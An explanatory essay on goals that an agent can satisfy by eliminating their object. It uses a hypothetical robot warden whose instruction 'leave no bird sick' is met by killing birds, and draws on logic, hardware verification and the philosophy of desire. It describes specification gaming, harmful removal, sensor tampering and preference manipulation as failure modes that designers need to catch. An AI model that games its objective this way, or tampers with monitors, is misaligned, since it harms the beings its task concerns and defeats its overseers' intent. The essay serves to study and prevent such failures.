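# Goals that an agent can satisfy by eliminating the thing the goal is about

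## What these goals are and how removal can satisfy them

A robot warden looks after five birds, one of which is sick. Its owner has told it to "leave no bird sick". The warden can satisfy this instruction as written by treating the sick bird until it recovers or by killing it, since both leave no bird sick. The wording doesn't rank one act above the other.

Many everyday goals, such as keeping a patient out of pain or leaving no customer with an unanswered complaint, are about a thing, being or group, called the object of the goal. People who set such goals usually assume, without saying so, that the object will continue to exist. Removal is any act after which the object no longer exists or no longer counts under the goal's wording. Killing is the plainest form, but letting a bird out of an aviary is also removal if the goal defines "bird" as "bird in this aviary".

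### Agents, rewards and returns

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes people, companies and thermostats as well as robots. A goal, here, is a condition that the agent tends to bring about. Philosophers have a similar account of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This account doesn't require feelings, so it can apply to a robot. It also doesn't limit which actions the agent might take. An agent whose goal is that no bird is sick is as disposed to kill sick birds as to treat them, unless another goal discourages killing. A human keeper has many other goals, including some that come from fondness for the birds,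 but the warden has only this one.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the designer expresses the goal in numbers. A reward function assigns a number to each step of what happens. A policy is a rule that selects an act in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

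Here r₀ is the first reward; r₁ is the next; and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the warden receives −1 at the end of each day on which some bird is sick and 0 at the end of any other day, with γ = 0.9. If it does nothing and the fifth bird stays sick forever, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. If medicine cures the bird on the third day, two days end with a sick bird and the return is −1.9. If the warden kills the bird on the first morning, the return is 0, the highest possible. Curing and killing satisfy the instruction equally well, but killing earns the higher return because the reward penalizes delay.

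The risk of future illness gives the warden a reason to kill the healthy birds as well, if it plans far enough ahead. If each healthy bird has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling sick on any given day, the chance that all five stay well for a year is 0.999 to the power of 1,825, or about 16 percent. An empty aviary is certain to have no sick birds. This reasoning describes the best policy under the reward, which a system in training may never find.

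### Why the wording comes out true

Take the fifth bird by itself and put the instruction as a conditional: if there is a bird, it is healthy. In classical logic "if A, then B" is false in exactly one case, where A is true and B is false. Once the bird is dead, A is false and the conditional is true. The same holds for statements about all the birds. Modern logic texts write "every bird is healthy" as

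∀x (Bird(x) → Healthy(x))

or in words, "for anything at all, if it is a bird, then it is healthy". Only an unhealthy bird could make that false, and an empty aviary contains none. Logicians call this vacuous truth. It carries no information about health, since "every bird is sick" is true of the empty aviary as well.

Similarly, a goal is vacuously satisfied when it counts as met only because nothing is left that could violate it. If the warden kills all five birds, it vacuously satisfies "leave no bird sick". If it kills only the fifth, it satisfies the instruction vacuously for that bird but not for the other four, which are well.

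Most English speakers take "every S is P" to imply that there are some Ss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* acknowledges. Anyone who wants that reading in a formula can add "and there are Ss", and a capable machine might interpret the instruction that way without the addition. But this helps only with affirmative wordings, and the warden's instruction is negative. Aristotle's logic, and the late medieval logic that grew out of it, required the subject to exist for an affirmative statement to be true, but not for a negative one. "No bird is sick" is true of an empty aviary on both the ancient view and the modern one.

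The fourteenth-century logician John Buridan observed that "every S is P" implies "no S is non-P", but that the reverse inference fails where there may be no Ss. An engineer makes the first inference by implementing "keep every bird healthy" as "subtract a point for each unhealthy bird". This rewording drops the requirement that the birds exist. Software follows the modern convention that "every S is P" is true when there are no Ss. A routine that checks whether every item in a list passes a test normally returns "true" for an empty list, and an evolved sorting program once passed its tests by returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

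### What the speaker takes for granted

Other goals pick out their object with "the", as in "keep the sick bird comfortable", and philosophers disagree about what happens when the object is missing. Their standard example is "The king of France is wise". On Bertrand Russell's 1905 theory, part of the sentence's meaning is that there is a king of France, so the sentence is false because there is none. Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, replied that a person who utters it today says something neither true nor false. The speaker presupposes the king, that is, takes his existence for granted without asserting it. Russell therefore requires the king to exist for the sentence to be true, while Strawson requires it for the sentence to be either true or false (Cohen 2008, *Strawson*).

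The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see whether the assumption remains, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011). "The king of France is not wise" still presupposes that France has a king. Likewise, "the sick bird is comfortable" and "the sick bird is not comfortable" both presuppose that the bird exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* (2009) gives a more everyday example. Someone who stands in front of the family car and says "The car will not start" takes it for granted that the family has a car, rather than telling them so. Likewise, an owner who tells a robot to "keep the sick bird comfortable" takes the bird's existence for granted and does not ask the robot to keep the bird alive. Leaving such a presupposition unstated does little harm in conversation, because talking about something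 doesn't make it stop existing. It can become a problem when an agent is given a goal, because the agent can act to make the goal's presupposition false.

Whether the warden has met the goal once the bird is dead depends on how we interpret "the sick bird is comfortable". On Russell's theory the sentence is false, so the warden has failed. On Strawson's it has no truth value. But programmers routinely add guards to stop software from crashing on a missing record, and a programmer might write the goal as "if there is a sick bird, the sick bird is comfortable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a sentence of this form, "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts". It is true when there is no knave under the strong Kleene rules, a standard way of reasoning with sentences that may lack a truth value. The guarded goal is likewise true when there is no sick bird, so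 the warden has met it.

The answer can rarely be left undefined, because a reward function has to return some number for the system to keep running. If the designer doesn't choose that number, a default value is used. Linguistic intuition is an uneven guide to the choice. Cohen regards truth-value gaps as the main weakness of Strawson's theory, since the theory must explain why a meaningful sentence should sometimes be neither true nor false. Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* also points out that people do not react to all such sentences alike. "The king of France is bald" seems impossible to evaluate, "The king of France is behind that door" seems plainly false, and some others might even seem true. The designer therefore has to stipulate what the object's absence counts as.

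### Removal, alteration, replacement and sensor deception

An agent can satisfy a goal in unwelcome ways that leave the object in existence, replace it with another, or change only the evidence about it. Distinguishing these ways is helpful because they need different remedies.

| Failure | What the warden does | The original bird afterwards | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Kills the sick bird | Gone | Counting the birds |
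| Alteration | Told to leave no bird hungry, drugs the birds so that they lose their appetite | Present but changed | Comparing each bird with its earlier condition |
| Replacement | Swaps the sick bird for a healthy one of the same species | Gone, with a substitute in its place | Identifying each bird, for instance by a leg ring |
| Sensor deception | Tampers with the monitor that reports the birds' health | Present and still sick | A second monitor out of the warden's reach |

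Of these, Stuart Russell has given the most attention to alteration. He warns that a machine that serves human preferences might gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives social-media feeds as an existing example. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable than by serving the tastes they already had. Counting the users would not reveal this change, since all of them are still there.

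Replacing a bird involves removing the original. Whether this is a problem depends on what the owner cared about. A commercial breeder may be content with any five healthy birds, but a child with a favourite will not be.

More accurate measurement of what a goal mentions can expose sensor deception, but it doesn't protect against removal. If the warden tampers with the monitor, a bird is still sick and the instruction is still unmet, which better monitoring would reveal. But if the warden kills the bird, an accurate monitor shows that no bird is sick. The fault is in the instruction, which doesn't require the warden to keep the birds alive.

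### Separate literatures and early warnings

The problem has no settled name because several fields came to it separately. Logicians discuss it under vacuous truth and existential import, the question of whether a statement implies that its subject exists. Philosophers of desire ask what happens to a desire when the condition it depends on does not hold, and some call such a desire cancelled, meaning neither satisfied nor frustrated. Ethicists ask whether a reason to spare a being pain is also a reason to want that being to exist. Machine-learning researchers usually include the problem in broader categories such as specification gaming, where a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose.

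In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes another broad category, perverse instantiation. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the book in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains it as pursuing a goal in a logical but perverse way that the programmers failed to anticipate. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. Bostrom places perverse instantiation among the failures that involve human extinction, but this example is a case of alteration because the people survive. A machine with the goal of ending human suffering could satisfy it by removal, since a world without people has no human suffering.

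Stuart Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, quotes him describing a robot that has the wrong objective and "pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". The institute's own example is a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner in a house without meat and cooks the cat, which the goal does not mention. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, drawn from the 2019 book, traces such harms to things that people value but left out of the goal. This explanation also covers the warden, but the warden's goal does mention the bird and leaves out only that it should continue to exist. A designer looking for forgotten things will easily overlook one that the instruction names.

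The designer of such a goal can start by checking whether its wording still holds when the object is gone. If it doesn't, the goal may need no repair. If it does, the designer next decides whether the object should go on existing or only fare well for as long as it exists. The second may be the better aim, since a good keeper might put down a bird in incurable pain. The choice between them determines what reward the agent should receive in states where the object is gone. If a reward applies only under some condition, the designer also has to make sure that the agent gains nothing by changing the condition. The designer can then limit side effects, to cover whatever the wording still misses, and finally test the trained agent, because its behaviour may not match the written goal.

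## Testing whether a goal is met when its object is gone

A designer can find out whether removal would satisfy a goal before building anything, by working out what the wording gives in four cases:

1. The object is present and well.
2. The object is present and badly off.
3. Part of the object is gone, with the worst-off part going first.
4. All of the object is gone.

If a goal scores higher when some or all of its object is gone than when the object is in bad condition, the agent has a reason to remove the object. If the goal scores just as high with some or all of the object gone as with the object present and in good condition, its wording gives the agent no reason to prefer improving the object's condition to removing it. If the goal has no defined value in one of these cases, the designer has to assign one.

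The table applies the test to five ways of writing the warden's goal. A well bird has health 1 and the sick bird has health 0.2.

| Wording | All five well | One sick | Sick bird killed | All five killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bird is sick | True | False | True | True |
| Average health | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| Total health | 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Minus the number of sick birds | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
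| At least five healthy birds | True | False | False | False |

The test starts by removing the worst-off part because that removal is the most likely to help meet the goal. If the goal is "no bird is sick," a designer who tested only the death of a healthy bird would find the goal still unmet and might wrongly conclude that the wording is safe.

### What the numbers reward

An agent scores exactly the same for killing the sick bird as for curing it, whether its goal is "no bird is sick", the highest average health or the fewest sick birds. As before, adding a penalty for delay then favours killing.

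Average health also gives the warden a reason to kill birds that aren't sick. If n birds have average health m, killing one with health h changes the average by

(m − h) / (n − 1)

For the sick bird this is (0.84 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.16. The change is positive for any bird less healthy than the average, and a flock whose birds differ in health always contains such a bird. Five birds with health 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 might all be considered well, but their average is 0.9, and the warden can raise it to 1 by killing all except the healthiest. The undefined entry in the table doesn't prevent this. If a programmer makes the software return 0 for an empty aviary, the warden can still raise the result by killing four birds and would lower it only by killing the last.

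Total health does better, because each death subtracts the dead bird's health from the total. But a wording that looks equivalent to it fails. Suppose the designer penalizes each bird's shortfall from full health instead. The sick bird's shortfall is 0.8, so the goal stands at −0.8, and it rises to 0 whether the warden cures the bird or kills it. An equation links the two wordings:

total health = number of birds − total shortfall

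As long as there are five birds, the two goals rank every outcome in the same order. Their rankings differ only when the number of birds changes, so a designer who tests them on a fixed flock will see no difference.

The result for total health also depends on where the scale has its zero. If the designer scores health from −1 to 1 by doubling each figure and subtracting 1, the well birds still score 1 but the sick bird scores −0.6. The total is now 3.4 with the sick bird alive and 4 with it dead, so the warden now gains by killing it, even though the birds' health is the same. The warden gains by killing any bird that scores below zero, and designers often choose the zero for convenience.

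The goal "at least five healthy birds" is still unmet after the warden kills the sick bird, so the warden gains nothing by killing it. But if no medicine works, the goal is unmet whether the aviary holds four healthy birds or none, so it gives the warden no reason to keep the four alive. The warden can also meet the goal by killing the sick bird and buying a healthy one, which raises total health too, from 4.2 to 5. Where an agent can obtain substitutes, the designer should repeat the test with removal followed by replacement.

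### "All" and "there is"

The true-or-false wordings in the table follow a general pattern. A universal ("all") statement is false only if there is a counterexample. Removal can take counterexamples away but can't add any, so it can make a universal goal true but never false. An existential ("there is") statement is true only if there is an example. Removal can't add examples either, so it can make an existential goal false but never true. Some existential goals survive a good deal of removal. For example, "There is a healthy bird" remains true until the warden kills the last healthy one.

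Grammar is a poor guide to whether a goal is universal or existential. "There are no sick birds" begins with "there are" but is universal, because a single sick bird would make it false. "Not every bird is sick" contains "every" but is existential, because a single well bird makes it true. One test is whether pointing to a particular bird could show that the goal has failed. If so, the goal is universal, and removing that bird may satisfy the goal.

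The Łoś–Tarski theorem of mathematical logic makes the pattern precise. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", applied to individual things and their properties and relations. A substructure is what remains after someone deletes some of the things and leaves the rest exactly as they were. Gurevich (2023) explains in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* that a universal sentence remains true in every substructure. The theorem adds the converse, that any first-order sentence that always stays true after such deletions is equivalent to a universal one. Sankaran (2018), in *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem*, dates the proof to 1954–55 and gives the example of a network in which every point has a link to every other. This remains true of the points left after a deletion. Similarly, if every two birds in an aviary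 get along, every two will still get along after some of the birds are removed.

In the theorem's dual form, which is more useful to a designer, existential sentences are the ones that always stay true when things are added. If removing things can never turn a goal from false to true, the goal's negation stays true after every removal. The negation is then equivalent to a universal sentence, and the goal itself to an existential one. So a first-order goal that can never be met by removing things can require only that certain things exist in certain conditions.

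A goal that only requires a minimum number of healthy birds can't forbid suffering among the others. "There are at least five healthy birds" is true of an aviary with five healthy birds and a sixth in agony. To rule out the sixth bird's condition, the designer has to add a requirement that covers every bird, such as "there are at least five birds and none is sick". The warden can then satisfy the goal by killing the sick bird, because five healthy birds remain.

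Some goals fall between the two extremes and survive removal as long as certain individuals remain. Sankaran calls a set of at most k such individuals a k-crux. "Some bird gets along with every other bird" has a crux of one, because the warden can remove any birds except the sociable one without making the goal false. "At least five healthy birds" has a crux of five. Sankaran proves that, if infinite structures are allowed, the sentences with a crux of at most k are those that can be reworded to begin with k "there is" phrases followed only by "all" phrases. A designer can count the "there is" phrases in such a wording to see how many individuals the goal protects, which may be far fewer than the owner cares about.

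### Limits of the theorem

The Łoś–Tarski theorem is about sentences that stay true after any removal from any structure. It doesn't determine whether a particular removal will satisfy a particular goal, so the designer still needs the four cases. It also doesn't cover averages and totals, which aren't sentences of first-order logic. Finally, it assumes that the remaining objects don't change, whereas real birds might fall ill after seeing others die.

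The converse half fails if only finite structures count, and every aviary is finite. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes conjectured in 1958 that it would still hold, and William Tait disproved this a year later, as Gurevich recounts. In one counterexample, birds stand in a line between two fixed posts, and cords may tie each bird or post only to the next in line. Consider the sentence "if no cord is missing, some bird wears a ring". Removing a bird from a fully tied line leaves a gap with no cord across it, which makes the "if" part false and the whole sentence true. So if the sentence is true of a finite line, it stays true whichever birds are removed. Yet it isn't equivalent to any universal sentence, because a universal sentence can constrain only a fixed number of birds at a time and the line may be longer.

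In finite aviaries too, removing birds never makes a true "all" goal false or a false "there is" goal true. Only the reverse inference, from how a goal behaves under removal to its form, can fail, and it does so only for contrived sentences.

### When every bird needs a mate

Some goals have a "there is" inside an "all", and removal can make them true, then false, then true again. One is "every bird has a mate", or in symbols

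∀x (Bird(x) → ∃y (Bird(y) ∧ Mate(x, y)))

Suppose that four of the warden's five birds form two pairs and the fifth has no mate. The goal is unmet because of the fifth bird, and the warden can meet it by killing that bird. If the warden then kills one of the remaining four, its partner has no mate and the goal is unmet again. The warden can fix this by killing the partner. Killing all the birds also meets the goal.

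The warden could leave any of 2⁵ = 32 sets of birds alive. Four of these satisfy the goal: both pairs, either pair alone, and no birds. By comparison, "No bird is sick" holds for the 16 sets without the sick bird. A designer who tries a single partial removal could easily miss all four. For a nested goal like this one, the test should include several partial removals, especially of birds that depend on one another.

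The same structure can be implicit in a single word. "No bird is lonely" is worded as a plain universal goal, but if "lonely" means having no companion, killing one bird can make another lonely.

### The empty domain

Standard logic can mislead someone who is testing total removal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic*, classical predicate logic presumes that a theory's domain, the collection of things that "all" and "there is" range over, is not empty. Logics that drop this presumption are called "inclusive."

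Killing all the birds does not usually empty the domain, because the warden, the perches and the feeders are still in it. The formula for "every bird is healthy" is then vacuously true, as before. But a designer might restrict the domain to birds to write the goal as "everything is healthy". Classical logic cannot represent an empty aviary in that notation. Under its rules, "everything is healthy" implies "something is healthy", so a program using them would wrongly conclude that a warden that keeps everything healthy must have at least one healthy bird. The usual convention for an empty domain counts statements beginning with "all" as true and those beginning with "there is" as false, which agrees with the last column of the table.

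Classical logic also requires every name to refer to something. If the goal names the fifth bird, the designer has to drop that requirement to test whether the bird is gone. Free logic drops it and has a symbol, E!, for stating separately that the named thing exists.

### Goals over time

Many goals describe a course of events instead of a single moment. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Every request is eventually answered" becomes

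□(request → ◇answer)

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula is a universal statement about moments, and only an unanswered request could make it false. A help desk can satisfy it by replying to its mail or by closing its inbox, and a controller that software builds automatically may likewise block the events that would oblige it to act.

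For the warden, the corresponding goal is "whenever a bird is sick, it is eventually well". Killing the fifth bird would permanently violate this goal, because the bird has been sick and would never be well. But the goal still gives the warden a reason to kill healthy birds, since doing so does not violate it and prevents illnesses that the warden might fail to cure.

Even that protection depends on the goal's wording. If the goal is "whenever a bird is sick, it is eventually no longer sick", a dead bird satisfies it, and the warden can again kill the fifth bird. For such goals, the designer should test removing the object both before and after the event that triggers the obligation. It is also safer to require a final condition that only a living bird can meet, such as eating normally or flying.

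### Vacuity detection in hardware verification

Chip designers had to deal with vacuous satisfaction in the 1990s, although no agent was trying to exploit their goals. They use model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a design and reports whether a formula holds in all of them. When a formula fails, the program can display a run that violates it. But if a formula requiring every request to be answered passes, an engineer can't tell from that result alone whether the design answers requests or never receives any. A design mistake or an overly strict assumption about the design's surroundings could stop requests from ever arising.

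In 1997 Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM reported that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The 20 percent summarizes their experience with designs whose mistakes engineers had not yet corrected. It shows that specialists who write formal goals often fail to notice when a goal has nothing to apply to, but it doesn't measure how often a learning agent would find a vacuous solution.

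Many engineers dealt with the problem by writing extra formulas by hand to check that the precondition of each requirement could occur. Beer and colleagues automated the check and published a fuller account in 2001. Their method tests whether each part of a formula affects whether the design passes. A formula passes vacuously if one of its parts could be replaced with any other formula and the design would still pass. Trying every replacement is impossible, but for a part that occurs only once, trying the most demanding replacement is enough.

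A test of the formula "every request is eventually answered" replaces one part at a time with the statement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. For "eventually answered", that is a statement that is always false. The formula is then true only if no request ever occurs, so a design that passes this version passed the original vacuously. For "request", the replacement is a statement that is always true. The formula then requires that at every moment an answer is still to come, so a design that passes this version keeps issuing answers whether or not anyone has made a request.

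If the design fails the version with the impossible answer, the model checker can display the run that made it fail. That run contains a request, which must eventually be answered because the design passed the original formula on every run. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness, meaning an example in which the formula holds and has something to apply to. An engineer can read it to check whether the design works as intended. For the warden's goal over time, an interesting witness would be a run in which a bird falls sick and recovers.

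Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Vacuity in practice* that, in published studies, users of these tools did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity required slow algorithms. A user could therefore wait a long time for a result of no interest. The researchers proposed looking only for temporal antecedent failure, which extends to temporal logic the case where the "if" part of a requirement never comes true. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicated a problem, and detecting it added negligible running time.

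Removing a goal's object produces the kind of vacuity called antecedent failure, but a good outcome can produce it too. If all five birds in an aviary stay well for a year, the goal "whenever a bird is sick, it is eventually well" passes because no bird was ever sick. It would pass for the same reason if the warden had killed them all on the first day. A vacuity check flags both cases, so the owner has to count the birds to tell them apart.

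### When software chooses how to satisfy the formula

Reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a system that satisfies a given formula, is a closer comparison with an agent. The software can choose any system that satisfies the formula, including one the designer would reject. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes an arbiter that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. The formula requires the arbiter to grant every request eventually and never to grant access to both processes at once. One system that satisfies it ignores requests and alternates access between the two processes forever, so every request is eventually granted, but processes also get access they didn't request.

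Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest, as a possible repair, changing "if there is a request, a grant eventually follows" to "there is a request if and only if a grant eventually follows". If the new formula is taken literally, no arbiter can guarantee it against arbitrary requests, because a moment without a request rules out all later grants and a request at the next moment requires one. The change also wouldn't prevent the goal from being met by eliminating requests. If no process ever makes a request and the arbiter never issues a grant, both sides of the "if and only if" are false at every moment, so the formula is true.

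Coverage analysis comes closer to the four-case test. It takes a system that satisfies a formula and changes one value in one of its states. If the change makes the formula false, the formula covers that value. Otherwise, the formula allows either value. For example, a designer could take an aviary with five healthy birds and change one bird from present to absent. "At least five healthy birds" becomes false, so it covers the bird's existence, but "no bird is sick" remains true and doesn't cover it.

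All these methods need a system to examine. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the harder problem of finding vacuity in a specification when there is no system yet. One approach is to look for requirements that every conforming system would satisfy vacuously. This wouldn't flag the warden's instruction, because an aviary of five well birds satisfies "no bird is sick" non-vacuously. The instruction is defective because an aviary with no birds in it would also satisfy it. Some authors use "vacuous" differently. Heim and Dimitrova (2024), in *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, call a requirement vacuous if the other requirements already imply it, a kind of redundancy that doesn't put the birds at risk.

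Vacuity detection also misses partial removal. Suppose the warden kills four healthy birds and then cures the sick one. The run in which that bird falls sick and recovers is an interesting witness for "whenever a bird is sick, it is eventually well", so the formula passes the check even though four birds died before they could fall sick.

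## Deciding whether you want the thing to exist or only to fare well if it does

A designer can use the four-case test to learn whether killing the sick bird would meet the warden's goal, but not whether the owner would object. The owner will object if they want the bird to live, but might not if they only want to spare it pain. Philosophers have studied this difference mainly in people's desires about their own lives, starting from an ancient argument that death can't harm the person who dies.

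### Lucretius and Williams on death

Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, argued that for a man to suffer a misfortune, "he must himself exist at the time ill is to befall him" (as translated in the University of Notre Dame's *Is immortality desirable?*). Death ends his existence, so no misfortune can befall him afterwards and he has no reason to fear death. Course notes from Pomona College add that, for Lucretius, the dead have no desires that could be frustrated. "Nothing bad is happening to him" is vacuously true of a dead man, because he no longer exists.

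The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Lucretius in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". He granted that Lucretius's argument works for some desires, which he called conditional because people have them on the condition that they will be alive. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) gives the desires for water and oxygen as standard examples. Categorical desires, such as wanting to see one's children grow up or to finish a novel, don't depend on that condition, and they can give a person a reason to stay alive.

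The desire not to be in pain is usually conditional on being alive. Pomona College's *Notes for December 5* points out that a person can avoid pain either by living without it or by dying. Someone whose desires were all conditional in this way would be close to indifferent between life and death.

Williams used the case of a person considering suicide to argue that people have other desires too:

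1. A person foresees some great evil and rationally considers suicide.
2. Suppose that all of this person's desires are conditional on being alive. They then concern only how life should go if it continues, and none of them gives a reason to continue it.
3. Death would serve the desire to avoid the evil as well as an escape would.
4. Yet such a person may decide to go on living.
5. Some desire must have settled that question, and a desire that applies only if the person stays alive can't have done so.
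6. The person therefore has at least one categorical desire. Death would prevent its satisfaction, so the person has a reason to regard death as an evil.

The fifth step is open to doubt, since people may also go on living out of habit. The sixth needs care too, because a person's desire can be independent of their own survival without giving them a reason to survive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes wanting Venice never to be destroyed, even after his death. That desire gives him a reason to stay alive only if he can do something for Venice by living.

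In Williams's argument, the person with the desire is also the one who may die. In the warden example, the owner has the desire and the bird may die, so the condition that matters is the bird's existence. An owner may want the bird to be free of pain if it is alive, and killing it would satisfy that desire as well as medicine would. But an owner who wants to hear the bird sing next spring needs it to be alive then.

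Owners may use the same words for either desire. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites Connie Rosati's observation that a desire to finish one's book could be of either kind. One writer might stay alive to finish it, while another wants to finish it only if she is going to be alive anyway. Similarly, two owners might both want "that bird healthy" but disagree about whether killing it would be a loss.

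Mitchell-Yellin prefers to base a person's reasons for living on values rather than desires, because people can feel alienated from their own desires. On this account, someone who values a thing tends to think it good, respond emotionally to what happens to it, see reasons for those responses, and want to protect or promote it. An owner who values the birds in this way would protect them without being told to, whereas the warden acts only on its instruction.

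### A desire whose condition fails

If a person who wants not to be in pain dies, it isn't obvious that death has satisfied the desire. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls it the standard view that a desire relates a person to a proposition, something that can be true or false. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. On this view, death has satisfied the person's desire if it is now true that they are not in pain.

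Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley rejected the standard view in their 2008 article "Desires", arguing that a desire relates a person to two propositions, one stating what the person wants and the other a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated in the usual way. If the condition does not hold, the desire is cancelled. An unconditional desire has a trivial condition that always holds, so nothing can cancel it.

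Richard Chappell discusses their account in *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008). One example is a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Since there is no Santa, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Another is a person who wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he loses his appetite and has no ice cream, nothing has thwarted his earlier desire. If asked whether he wanted the ice cream even if he no longer felt like it, he would have answered "of course not!"

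McDaniel and Bradley compare a cancelled desire to a conditional bet. If the bet's condition isn't met, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. They also compare a cancelled desire to the sentence "The king of France is wise", which Strawson thought was neither true nor false.

McDaniel and Bradley's main argument concerns a man, called Tom in Shaw's version, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. The standard view implies that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley find both implications plainly wrong and conclude that a desire can be neither satisfied nor frustrated.

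### Wanting a conditional to be true

A defender of the standard view might put the condition inside what the person wants. The owner would then have a single desire, that if the bird is alive, it is comfortable. Shaw recounts that several philosophers have proposed versions of this idea, and that McDaniel, Bradley and Shieva Kleinschmidt have offered counterexamples to many of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* has a simple example of the difficulty. A woman enters a competition that she will probably lose, and she wants a friend to tell Fred straight away if she wins. In classical logic, "if she wins, the friend tells Fred" is true whenever she loses. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance of winning and the friend is as likely to tell Fred as not. Suppose too that winning is worth 10 to her if Fred hears at once and 9 if he doesn't, and losing is worth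 0. If the conditional is true, she has almost certainly lost, and her expected value is about 0.05. If it is false, she has won but the friend hasn't told Fred, so she gets 9. She should therefore hope it is false, even though she wants the friend to tell Fred if she wins.

The linguist Kai von Fintel gives the example of Dawn, a roulette player who has bet on 8 and 11. If the number is odd, she wants it to be 11. On the reading he calls "restricted" in *Conditional desires*, Dawn compares only the odd numbers and prefers 11. She isn't hoping for the classical conditional "if the number is odd, it is 11" to be true, because a 4 would make it true and lose her the bet.

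Some conditional desires seem to be wishes that a conditional be true. One of von Fintel's examples is wanting a light to go on if someone opens a door, and the light's owner presumably doesn't mind if the door stays shut. Von Fintel also describes a way to treat Dawn's desire like this one, using a non-classical conditional that is neither true nor false when its condition fails and comparing only the cases where it has a truth value. This yields the same preferences as the restricted reading, so a designer needn't settle the dispute about logical form. Either way, the desire as stated doesn't compare the cases where the condition holds with those where it fails.

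Commands raise the same problem. In another example from the encyclopedia, a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse smothers the patient. If the doctor had ordered the nurse to make a classical conditional true, the nurse could claim to have carried out the order.

A defender of the classical reading can reply that everyone tacitly understands that killing the patient is an unreasonable way to obey. The encyclopedia tests this reply on a milder case. A head of department agrees to arrange for Fred to give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended, and then works hard to prevent the extension. She hasn't done what Fred asked at all, so it seems wrong to say that she did it in an unintended way.

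On the account favored in the encyclopedia, a conditional command has the force of a command only if its condition holds. The nurse has therefore neither obeyed nor disobeyed the doctor, because by morning there was no order to change the dressing. The objection to the killing has to come from something other than the order, such as the nurse's general duty to patients, and a warden with a single goal has no such duty.

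### Frustrated, outweighed or cancelled

Chappell accepts that desires can be cancelled but thinks philosophers are tempted to overuse the idea. A student suggested that someone might desire tea on the condition that there is sugar. Chappell thinks this person more plausibly wants tea and sugar, so a lack of sugar frustrates the desire rather than cancelling it. His test is whether going without is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view.

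A designer can ask the bird's owner the same question. If the owner would see the bird's death as a loss, "I want it comfortable" probably means "I want it alive and comfortable", and death frustrates that desire. If the owner would see no loss, the owner wants the bird to be comfortable if it is alive, and death cancels that desire.

A good reason to end a bird's life doesn't by itself show that the desire for its survival was conditional. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its fulfillment not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell replies that he would still want Bob to be happy and would lament Bob's unhappiness, but would want even more to avoid the deaths, so the desire is outweighed rather than cancelled. Bradley, commenting on Chappell's post, agreed that this was the better account of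 the case.

An owner who puts down a bird in incurable pain may be in the same position. An owner who still wants the bird to live, but wants more to end its pain, will want to use a cure if someone discovers one. If the designer writes the goal as if the owner no longer wanted the bird to live, the warden has no reason to check for a cure.

Some owners will never have considered the bird's death. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a follow-up by Chappell, reports a suggestion by Liz Harman about a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up. Harman thinks the desire may be unconditional but not fully thought through, since the child assumes he will still want the job. Chappell prefers to treat it as conditional, because that explains why a man who has lost interest in the job is no worse off for becoming something else. If Harman is right, the designer can't simply infer the condition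 from what the owner already wants, and the owner may have to decide when asked.

The designer should also ask whether the owner wants the bird alive for its own sake or only as a means. Chappell's example is a prisoner who wants a hacksaw in order to escape. Having the saw doesn't console him if he stays in prison, and he doesn't miss it if he escapes without it. An owner who keeps the fifth bird only to calm the other four might lose nothing if it died and they stayed calm.

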